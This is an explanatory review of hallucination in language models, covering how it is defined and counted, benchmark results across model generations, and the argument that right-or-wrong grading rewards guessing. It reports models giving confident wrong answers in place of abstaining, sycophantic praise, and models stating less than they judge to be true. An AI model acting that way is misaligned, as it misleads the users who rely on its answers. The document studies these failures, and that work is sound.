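# Hallucination in language models: where effort has reduced it and where it has not

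## What hallucination is and how it is counted

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents and write code. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Hallucinations usually read as smoothly as true statements, so readers can't easily spot them from the writing alone.

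In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles with three different years, all wrong. Unlike the wrong birthdays, the dissertation titles are fabrications, which are hallucinations that invent a thing, such as a paper, court case, quotation or software package.

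Some authors prefer the word "confabulation". NIST, the US standards agency, made it the official term in its 2024 guidance on generative AI, partly because commenters had objected that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. OpenAI had acknowledged much the same problem in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) but kept "hallucination", as most of the field has. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, treats hallucination as a form of misinformation but distinguishes it from the human kind. Researchers usually trace human misinformation to bias, motive or deceit, whereas a language model produces falsehoods without any of these.

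Developers have tried for years to reduce hallucination, and researchers disagree about how much this work can reduce it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they count as a hallucination and what denominator they use to calculate the rate.

### The world and the document

A model's statement can be unfaithful to a document the model was supposed to use, or it can be false about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. If an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model's summary reports that the agency rejected it, the summary is unfaithful to its source. If a model writes that hunters wiped out the Parisian Tiger in 1885, the statement is false regardless of any source document, because no such animal existed.

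A statement is often both false and unfaithful to its source, but it can be only one of these. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who supplies a document placing the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the games took place. A model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but unfaithful to the document. Shao opens with a case of the reverse from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries above search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The summary was false, but it followed its source well enough. In a grounding failure, which is different from both, the model cites a real source that does not support its claim.

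Terms for the types of hallucination are inconsistent. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a benchmark of questions in Arabic, uses the common labels "factual" for errors about the world and "faithfulness" for departures from the supplied text. Other papers use "extrinsic" and "intrinsic", with meanings that vary from paper to paper. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report uses "open-domain" and "closed-domain". On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4's improvement over its predecessor GPT-3.5 depended on the type of error. It scored 19 percentage points higher at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones.

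Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly than most, as output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text it was given. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong but consistent with the training data, so Bang and colleagues class it as a failure of factuality, which calls for fresher information rather than better behaviour. The distinction is sensible but hard for outsiders to apply, since developers seldom let anyone inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues have to assume that most advanced models trained on Wikipedia, and they test against that. NIST's broader definition covers both false content and output that diverges from the user's input, so it counts the Tokyo answer as a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators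 Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) finds that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures, so it is worth checking which definition a figure is based on before comparing it with another.

### How a model comes to its answers

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of text in which nobody has labeled the sentences true or false. It learns spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows patterns. A stranger's birthday doesn't, so a model that has seen it once or never has little basis for predicting it. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which people or other programs score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

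A reasoning model has gone through reinforcement learning that trains it to write out long working before it answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, and so are the "thinking" versions of GPT-5. Retrieval comes in later, when somebody asks a question: software finds documents, on the web or in a private collection, and passes them to the model to answer from. A model that answers without search or documents is working closed-book. (This is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's "closed-domain", where the model has a document and should stick to it.)

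### Three outcomes and what to divide by

A model asked a factual question with a single right answer can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know".

The best-known test built on this scheme is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI researchers released in 2024 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). A typical question is which US television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* first appeared on (KVOS-TV). Two people had to arrive at the same answer independently, and the answer could not be one that changes over time. To keep the test hard, the writer of each question looked at four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions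 are still faulty, mostly because the question is ambiguous or reputable sources conflict.

Because of that selection, a model that gets 60% of SimpleQA wrong would get a smaller share of ordinary questions wrong. SimpleQA is useful for comparing models, but its focus on obscure facts makes it a poor guide to how often users will meet an error.

*C* is the number of correct answers, *W* the number of wrong answers, *A* the number of abstentions, and *N* the total, so *N* = *C* + *W* + *A*. Every common measure is some ratio of these. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025), a post accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports SimpleQA results for two small reasoning models, o4-mini and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others follow from them.

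| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *C* / *N* | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | *W* / *N* | 26% | 75% |
| Abstention rate | *A* / *N* | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | *C* / (*C* + *W*) | 46% | 24% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | *W* / (*W* + *A*) | 33% | 99% |
| Net score | 100 × (*C* − *W*) / *N* | −4 | −51 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks o4-mini first, because it answered 24% of questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22%. But o4-mini also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers, and it did worse on every other measure in the table. Kalai and colleagues use this result to argue that accuracy rankings give developers an incentive to train models that guess.

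The conditional hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of holding back, out of all the questions it did not get right. For gpt-5-thinking-mini that is 26 out of 78, or about 33%. For o4-mini it is 75 out of 76, or about 99%. This measure and the net score both come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* also has a "partially correct" grade, which is included in the denominators.

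Wei and colleagues propose a score in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. The net score is the case *p* = 1. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26*p* and o4-mini scores 24 − 75*p*, so the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, scores higher when *p* is above 2/49, or about 0.04. It is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a confident wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good. Wei and colleagues use *p* = 9 to illustrate a severe penalty. To score above zero at that setting, a model must be right on more than 90% of the questions it attempts, and none of the models they tested reached that level.

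Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, which gives gpt-5-thinking-mini about 30 and o4-mini about 24. This puts the two models in the right order, but the F-score has a flaw, which they acknowledge. The formula simplifies to 2*C* / (*N* + *C* + *W*), so one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 30 therefore gains by guessing whenever it has a better than 15% chance of being right, whereas under the net score it gains only when that chance is above 50%.

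All of these can mislead when taken alone. A model that answers one question correctly and skips the rest has perfect accuracy on attempted questions. A model that never answers has a conditional hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues note that this net score would have placed it fourth among their 36 models. The safest approach is to ask for *C*, *W* and *A* and calculate the rates oneself.

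The phrase "hallucination rate" has at least three meanings in print. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, Bang and colleagues divide them by attempted questions, and Artificial Analysis divides them by questions not answered correctly. On identical data, these definitions give gpt-5-thinking-mini a hallucination rate of 26%, 54% or 33%, in that order, and o4-mini one of 75%, 76% or 99%. The gap between the models is 22 points by Bang and colleagues' measure and 66 points by Artificial Analysis's.

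### The soft edge between a wrong answer and no answer

The three-way scheme depends on a judgment about what counts as an abstention, and nearly always another language model makes that judgment by following written rules. SimpleQA's rules are strict about hedging. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too, though the model is not sure, counts as wrong. A reply suggesting that the user look it up counts as an abstention.

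Later researchers have changed which replies count as wrong and which as not attempted. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had an automatic grader mark the same replies ten times and found that its verdicts varied on soft refusals and on replies claiming that the information does not exist. They rewrote the rules so that a reply listing several candidate answers without settling on one counts as an abstention. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of the test, found that the grader was counting irrelevant answers and garbled text as "not attempted", which made the model look better. The grading prompt printed in *Cortex* (2026) counts an incomplete answer as wrong, whereas Wei and colleagues count a reply as not attempted if it leaves out part of the answer but contradicts none of it. Differences in grading rules alone can produce a gap of a few points between two published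 error rates.

The instructions given to the model also matter. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to answer only if it is confident. For its *SimpleQA Verified* results, the research organisation Epoch AI tells models that the exercise is "a guessing game, not a test" and that a wrong guess carries no penalty. This is reasonable because Epoch AI wants to learn how much a model can recall, but the resulting abstention rate isn't comparable to one measured under Jackson and colleagues' instructions.

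The contrast between the two small models is far too large for such things to explain. Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed duplicates (119 of the original questions asked about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities), corrected answers, and allowed a margin on most large numbers. They then ran o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini (the name outside developers use for gpt-5-thinking-mini) without search. GPT-5 Mini got 17% right and 23% wrong and abstained on 60%, while o4-mini got 23% right and 74% wrong. Their conditional hallucination rates are about 28% and 95%, respectively, yet o4-mini, which guesses more, again ranks first on accuracy. Haas and colleagues add that models score nearly perfectly with tools switched on, so all these figures describe only closed-book recall.

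### Questions, claims and citations

Most real answers are longer than a name or a date, and researchers usually score these longer answers by counting claims. A grader splits the text into claims that it can check separately. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a sentence about the flag of the Empress of Japan splits into three claims: the flag has a chrysanthemum on it, its background is white, and it is square. The error rate is the share of claims that fail the check.

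Rates per claim and rates per question can differ enormously for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the GPT-5 models, reports that the larger gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly without web access. On requests for biographies and long explanations, also without web access, between 1.1% and 3.7% of its claims were false, according to OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The rates differ because SimpleQA's writers deliberately chose hard questions, while in a long answer the model largely chooses what to assert, and most of what it asserts is well known. Padding an answer with safe statements lowers the rate further. A very short answer can also lower it, so Bang and colleagues also score how many supported claims a reply contains, up to 32.

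A low rate per claim can still mean a high rate per answer. If 5% of claims are false and errors fall independently, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. In practice errors cluster. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes a test in which tools such as ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM answered questions about a supplied set of documents, as a reporter might ask them to. Twelve of the 40 responses contained a hallucination. The study rated five hallucinations alarming, 14% of the total, which implies about 36 hallucinations, or an average of three per affected response. More answers were therefore free of hallucinations than the total number would suggest, but the affected answers were less reliable.

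The unit also affects how large an improvement looks. OpenAI checked answers to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, and its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives both counts. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of claims containing an error fell 65%, from 12.7% to 4.5%, while the share of responses containing at least one major error fell 78%, from 22.0% to 4.8%. Part of the difference arises because the count by claim includes minor errors and the count by response does not. The grader was itself a language model, and it agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and thought the grader tended to be more accurate. That may well be so, but the measurement's validity then depends on OpenAI's own judgment of the disputed quarter.

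Counting by question misses some invented details that counting by claim would include. Under the rules of Haas and colleagues, as under SimpleQA's, graders consider only the part of a reply that answers the question and ignore anything extra that does not contradict the reference answer. A model can name the right person, invent a career for them, and still be graded correct. Alansari and Luqman record such replies separately, as partial hallucinations.

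Counting fabricated citations requires a rule for references that cite real papers but get details wrong. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which examines systems that answer scholarly questions, documents references to real papers with the wrong journal, authors or DOI, the code that identifies a paper online. In one reference, all the author information was wrong except a single author's name. The same bibliography can yield a low rate if only nonexistent papers are counted and a high one if any false detail counts. The rate also varies with subject matter. Shao cites work by Volk and colleagues in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were hallucinated, well below the rates in earlier studies, when the questions concerned science on which experts broadly agree.

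### What a response to effort would look like

The response to effort is how far a failure rate falls when developers apply a given method. Measuring it in three-outcome data ideally means comparing a model that uses the method with a similar model that doesn't, on the same questions and with the same prompt and grading rules. Published comparisons seldom meet all these conditions. A model can also change while keeping the same name. GPT-4o got 38% of SimpleQA right in the 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues and 44% in the GPT-5 system card nine months later, where OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models.

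A lower error rate means more right answers, more abstentions, or both. From OpenAI's o4-mini to its gpt-5-thinking-mini, wrong answers fell by 49 per hundred questions, abstentions rose by 51, and right answers fell by 2. The newer model made fewer errors on this test because it abstained more often, not because it recalled more facts.

The same numbers give a rough check of whether a model abstains on the right questions. If o4-mini had abstained at random until it answered only 48 of every 100 questions, it would have got about 12 right and 36 wrong. Gpt-5-thinking-mini also answered 48, but got 22 right and 26 wrong. This suggests that it abstained mostly on questions it would have missed, but doesn't prove it, because the two models differ in much besides their readiness to abstain. The larger models from the same two generations changed far less. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, wrong answers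 fell from 46% to 40% and right answers rose from 54% to 55%, which OpenAI calls a slight improvement.

None of this measures the effort put into reducing hallucination. OpenAI writes in the system card that reducing factual hallucinations was one focus of GPT-5's training, and that the work covered both browsing and answers from the model's own knowledge, but it doesn't give the budget, staff hours or share of computing power. Developers rarely disclose such things, so this report has to judge effort by which methods a developer adopted, such as training a model to abstain or connecting it to a search engine. This is a crude measure because it can't distinguish a method that barely works from one that a developer barely tried. New models also usually arrive with several methods at once, so it is often unclear which of them caused an improvement.

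## The view that hallucination is yielding to effort

Optimists treat hallucination as an engineering fault that shrinks as developers work on it, though unevenly and perhaps never to zero. They can point first to the laboratories' own comparisons of successive models. OpenAI, for example, found that major errors in ChatGPT-style conversations fell by more than three-quarters from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

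That is an impressive fall for one generation, but OpenAI picked the prompts and ran the grader, and the same two models' error rates on SimpleQA were only six points apart. Better support for the optimists comes from outsiders. Some have repeated old experiments on new models, and others have tracked results on a single test over time.

### Old findings on new models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, asked how long a published finding about large language models (LLMs) stays true. The two Stanford researchers repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models included small and large ones, and only some had weights that anyone can download.

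For each finding, they measured the effect in the new models as a proportion of the effect in the original paper, so 1 means the effect is as strong as it was and 0 means it has gone. They fitted a trend line to these values by model release date and read off its value at 30 September 2026. If that value was 0.2 or less, they called the finding expired.

| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
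| Expired | 22 | 44% | Fabricated citations; miscounted letters; facts missed in the middle of long texts; right answers abandoned when a user objects |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Invented software package names; hallucinations in niche domains; susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Models favouring their own output when they act as judges; praise that follows the user's preference; "random" numbers that are not evenly spread |

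The most striking result for hallucination is the drop in fabricated citations. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They tried to find every work it cited, and 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely fabricated a citation. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, writes that "the current frontier is at or approaching zero", but insists that any rate above zero is too high.

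Newer models do better on invented package names and niche-domain errors than the models in the original papers, but they still make both kinds of error. Invented package names matter because a programmer may try to install whatever the model recommends, and niche-domain errors matter because the reader is less likely to spot them.

Queen and Zou report that within 15 months of publication most of the 50 findings had stopped holding or shrunk substantially. Gubailovsky (2026), in a Russian article titled *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, picks out two extremes in how quickly flaws faded. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem, but kept describing Black women in stereotyped terms as "resilient" for more than three years. A chart accompanying the article shows about 60% of the flaws still visible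 two years after publication. This is compatible with the 15-month figure if a weakened flaw still counts as visible.

The 44% will probably rise. According to Gubailovsky, the findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, so the newest had less than a year to fade before September 2026. The lifespans of the oldest findings are harder to determine because the earliest model on the panel came out in July 2024, and an effect could have disappeared before then without anyone on the project noticing.

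Optimists can also conclude that the research literature makes hallucination look worse than it now is. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measured the lag between models and papers across 1,845 publications, nearly nine-tenths of them journal articles. The models tested had a median age of 474 days when the papers were published online. That median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026, when 503 of the 732 publications tested models at least a year old. Turner gives the example of OpenScholar, a system for synthesising scientific literature, which appeared to avoid false citations better than a frontier model, but the comparison used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, said in the Axios article *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

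This complaint is fair for hallucination rates but much less so for other research on the subject. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, points out that one new release can overturn a ranking of models, whereas a finding about students' trust or a clinic's working habits may stay informative for much longer. An old result can also remain the best evidence about an old model, which matters to anyone still using that model.

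### A running score

Optimists can follow scores over time on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis. Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources.

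The benchmark tests what a model knows without looking anything up. Jackson and colleagues argue that this knowledge still matters when a model can search the web, because the model has to know what to search for. Their example is a question about "MCP". A model that hasn't learned that this stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, may search for something else.

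At the launch, most models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. The best scores have risen steeply since.

| | November 2025 | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 (version 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best net score | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Lowest conditional hallucination rate | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 17% (Grok 4.20) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

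The autumn figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised set of questions that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October. The company removed questions that nearly all the leading models answer correctly, along with those it had previously made public. It also added new questions and repaired ambiguous or faulty ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average than on version 1, with a median drop of 0.6. The revision made the test slightly harder, so easier questions can't explain the rise from 33 to 54.

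The published scores and rates also suggest that, roughly, Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of questions correctly and 31% incorrectly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. The gain therefore reflects both more knowledge and more restraint. Wrong answers from the top-scoring model fell by more than four-fifths in about a year, on questions its developers had not written. This drop is probably the best single piece of evidence for the optimistic view.

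The two newest flagship models support this view less clearly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1 and Astra the second highest. But Astra's conditional hallucination rate is 59%, which means that when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more often than it declines to answer. The rate for OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol is 55%.

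Astra gets most questions right, which limits how many it can get wrong. The previous Fable, version 5.1, reached 68% accuracy. If Astra at least matched that, as its second place suggests, it answered at most about 19% of questions wrongly, and its net score is about 49 or higher. That score would be far above that of any model available a year earlier, but Astra would still have several times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon.

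Progress has been uneven across companies. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had conditional hallucination rates more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, or roughly 80% and above. The rate has since fallen to 59% for OpenAI's flagship and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The test was revised between these measurements, but the revision changed scores too little to explain a gap of that size. If Google could lower its rate that far in a year, OpenAI's slower progress probably reflects its priorities or methods more than a fixed limit on what is possible. Optimists would expect this, but it also means that a new model from a leading laboratory may hallucinate more than a rival's older one.

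### Tuned tests and hidden models

Developers know about these tests and may simply be training models to pass them. The crudest way would be to have the models memorise the answers. Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the original 6,000 questions and said they hoped to help laboratories build more reliable models.

The best score rose by 28 points between November 2025 and spring 2026, and most of that gain must have come from something other than memorisation. Suppose a model has a net score of *s* on the private nine-tenths of the test and has memorised every public answer. Its overall score is then 0.9*s* + 10, which is 10 − 0.1*s* higher than it would be without memorisation. Memorisation therefore adds 10 points for a model that would otherwise score zero, and at most about 7 for a model with an overall score of 33. Version 1.1 then dropped the old public questions, and scores barely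 changed.

Artificial Analysis also compared results on public and private questions for 86 models at the launch of version 1.1. The correlation was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points, with scores slightly lower on the public questions. This is weak evidence that models gain no advantage from having seen the questions, because the public set was new and Artificial Analysis had calibrated it to match the private set on accuracy, hallucination rates and overall performance. The close agreement is therefore partly by design. The comparison will be much more informative in a year or so, once developers have had time to train on the new public questions. If public scores then rise above private ones, memorisation is the likely reason.

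A developer can also tune a model more subtly, by training it on thousands of new questions in the same style, each short and obscure with one right answer, until it becomes good at deciding when to answer that sort of question. This is harder to rule out because the model's private scores would rise along with its public ones. The improvement would be real, but it might not carry over to a long report or a legal brief, where nobody asks the model whether it is sure of each claim.

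Queen and Zou's study has a similar weakness, because they reused the original experiments. Finlayson told Axios that AI companies spend their time on "producing models that respond to observed problems". For an optimist this is how progress happens, but it also means that widely cited flaws are the most likely to receive attention, and a sample of 50 such flaws may disappear faster than flaws nobody has written about. Researchers could check this by retesting the expired findings with new prompts on related tasks, such as asking for the sources behind a single claim instead of a short literature review.

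Queen and Zou acknowledge that a finding can expire even if the effect remains strong in some individual models, and that some models on their panel still fabricate citations. The threshold allows a good deal of fabrication. If the effect is simply the share of citations that are fake, a fifth of the original 55% is 11%, so the finding would still count as expired if the trend line ended at about one fake citation in nine. If 18 models never invented a citation and two did so half the time, the average would be 5%, well within the limit, but anyone relying on one of those two models would be no better off than a user of ChatGPT in 2023.

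The best score on a leaderboard leaves out even more, since it describes only one model, often at its most expensive setting. It shows what developers can now achieve, and the optimists have strong evidence of that. They have little evidence about how much hallucination people encounter, which depends on the models they use. Many people use free, small or older ones.

### What the view predicts

If hallucination is yielding to effort, every kind of it should decline, and faster where developers work harder on it and their methods suit it better. The three hallucination findings that Queen and Zou tested fit this view so far, because fabricated citations have mostly disappeared and the other two failures have diminished. The three findings that grew stronger are not about hallucination.

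It is less clear why the speeds differ. Developers do not seem to have simply started with the errors that are easiest for a computer to check, because invented package names have outlasted invented citations, even though a program can look up a package in a public registry as easily as a citation in a library catalogue. Publicity may matter more, since fake references have caused so much embarrassment, but this is a guess.

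The view would be hard to defend if some kind of hallucination stayed level or grew over several generations of models while developers were trying to reduce it. One candidate is a form of grounding failure reported by Zyskind (2026) in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, which tested how models describe unanswered research questions, using 40 from newly accepted papers. Models tended to make these questions sound partly studied and to overstate what related papers had established. GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied when asked for a direct judgement, but stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

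All six frontier systems in the study had gaps of this kind, from 30 to 90 percentage points. Across 22 models that received identical papers, the more capable ones made better judgements and had larger gaps. This is a problem for the view that general progress will remove hallucination, though it doesn't quite show that hallucination is growing. The gap is the difference between what a model can judge and what it reports, so it widens whenever judgement improves and reporting stays poor, even if the number of misleading answers stays the same.

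Zyskind also found a remedy aimed at this specific failure. Zyskind replaced the model's free-form writing about whether a question was open with a fixed answer, built from the model's own judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited. Astra's rate of plain reporting rose from 8% to 95%, and all six systems improved, which several generations of better models had not achieved.

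## The view that models guess because guessing is rewarded

A model may answer confidently even when it could detect its own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues attribute this largely to how developers grade models, an argument they made in OpenAI's September 2025 paper and again in *Nature* in April 2026 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). They argue that hallucination begins in pretraining, for statistical reasons, and persists after post-training because most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know".

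### Why guessing wins

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. OpenAI gives the example of a question about a birthday that the model never learned. Any date the model names, such as 10 September, will earn the point about once in 365 such questions, whereas abstaining never will. Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains.

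Kalai and colleagues prove this formally and call the proof trivial. The proof also applies to models with search, because guessing still scores better than leaving the answer blank when the search finds nothing useful.

The proof is about scores, so linking it to models' behaviour takes a further argument. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so they tend to drop methods that lower the main score. They contrast hallucination with the habit of opening every reply with "Certainly". Developers can remove that habit with one dedicated test, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But abstaining lowers scores on almost all other tests, so a few hallucination tests can't outweigh them.

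This is plausible, but it would be more convincing with evidence from inside a laboratory, such as a case where a developer shelved a method because accuracy fell. Kalai and colleagues instead simulate that choice. They asked four leading models the SimpleQA questions with and without a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

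| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Net score, scoring not stated | Net score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

Each arrow runs from the plain model to the model with the remedy. For Gemini 3 Pro, the remedy cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% and right answers from 71% to 61%. For all four models, the remedy lowers accuracy but raises the net score, so a developer who would reject it based on accuracy alone would adopt it based on the net score. The net score rises even when the model isn't told about the penalty, so most of this reversal comes from including a penalty in the score.

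### Ten benchmarks

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. The leaderboards, which together cover ten benchmarks, were Stanford's HELM Capabilities, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

| Method of grading | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
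|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH, Humanity's Last Exam (partly multiple choice) | None |
| Automatic checks on the output | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| Rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | Some |

Even WildBench, which uses real users' requests, may favour bluffing. Its scoring instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than a reply that contains a hallucination.

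Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a measure of hallucination, because a model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence in each answer would be perfectly calibrated.

The survey shows that the best-known leaderboards mostly used right-or-wrong grading, but it has gaps. HELM's wider collection includes tests on which "I don't know" is sometimes the correct answer. Most of the ten benchmarks test mathematics, reasoning or programming, so a habit of guessing learned there would have to carry over to questions about birthdays and dissertations. Public benchmarks are also not the reward signals that laboratories use in reinforcement learning, and outsiders rarely see those signals.

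### A penalty tied to a confidence target

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence target *t* and state it in the question. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. The denominator is positive, so answering pays only when *p* is greater than *t*.

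With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2; the *Nature* version has 3.) Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of answering one question correctly and a 0.9 chance of answering another correctly. Answering the harder question earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and answering the easier one earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. Answering both averages zero, the same as staying silent, while answering only the easier question averages 0.6. Under ordinary grading, the model would answer both and score 1.5 points on average.

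The net score is the case *t* = 0.5, and the ninefold penalty that Wei and colleagues used as an illustration corresponds to *t* = 0.9. An examiner can get the same effect by giving one point for a right answer, *t* points for abstaining and zero for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.75, a model with a 60% chance of being right does better to abstain, because answering would earn it only 0.6 points on average.

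Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty stated in the prompt, which they call an open rubric, and used in mainstream benchmarks instead of separate hallucination tests. The case for stating the penalty is that no single value suits every use. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, while an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone. If a benchmark hides its penalty, developers have to guess how cautious to make their model, and no model will be best under every penalty unless it is always right. Stating the penalty in the prompt lets one model adjust its caution to each case.

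Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, for every target *t*, it answers when its chance of being right exceeds *t* and abstains otherwise. Such a model need not state a number, whereas ordinary calibration concerns the number a model attaches to an answer, such as "80% sure". An auditor can test for behavioural calibration by asking the same questions at several targets. As *t* rises, the model should answer the same number of questions or fewer, and the share of its answers that are correct should exceed *t* at each target.

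### Whether models can follow the rule

The rule helps only a model that can estimate its own *p* and acts on that estimate. In the *Nature* experiment, all four models abstained more as the target rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found even less response. The leading models tested almost never abstained, even under extreme penalties.

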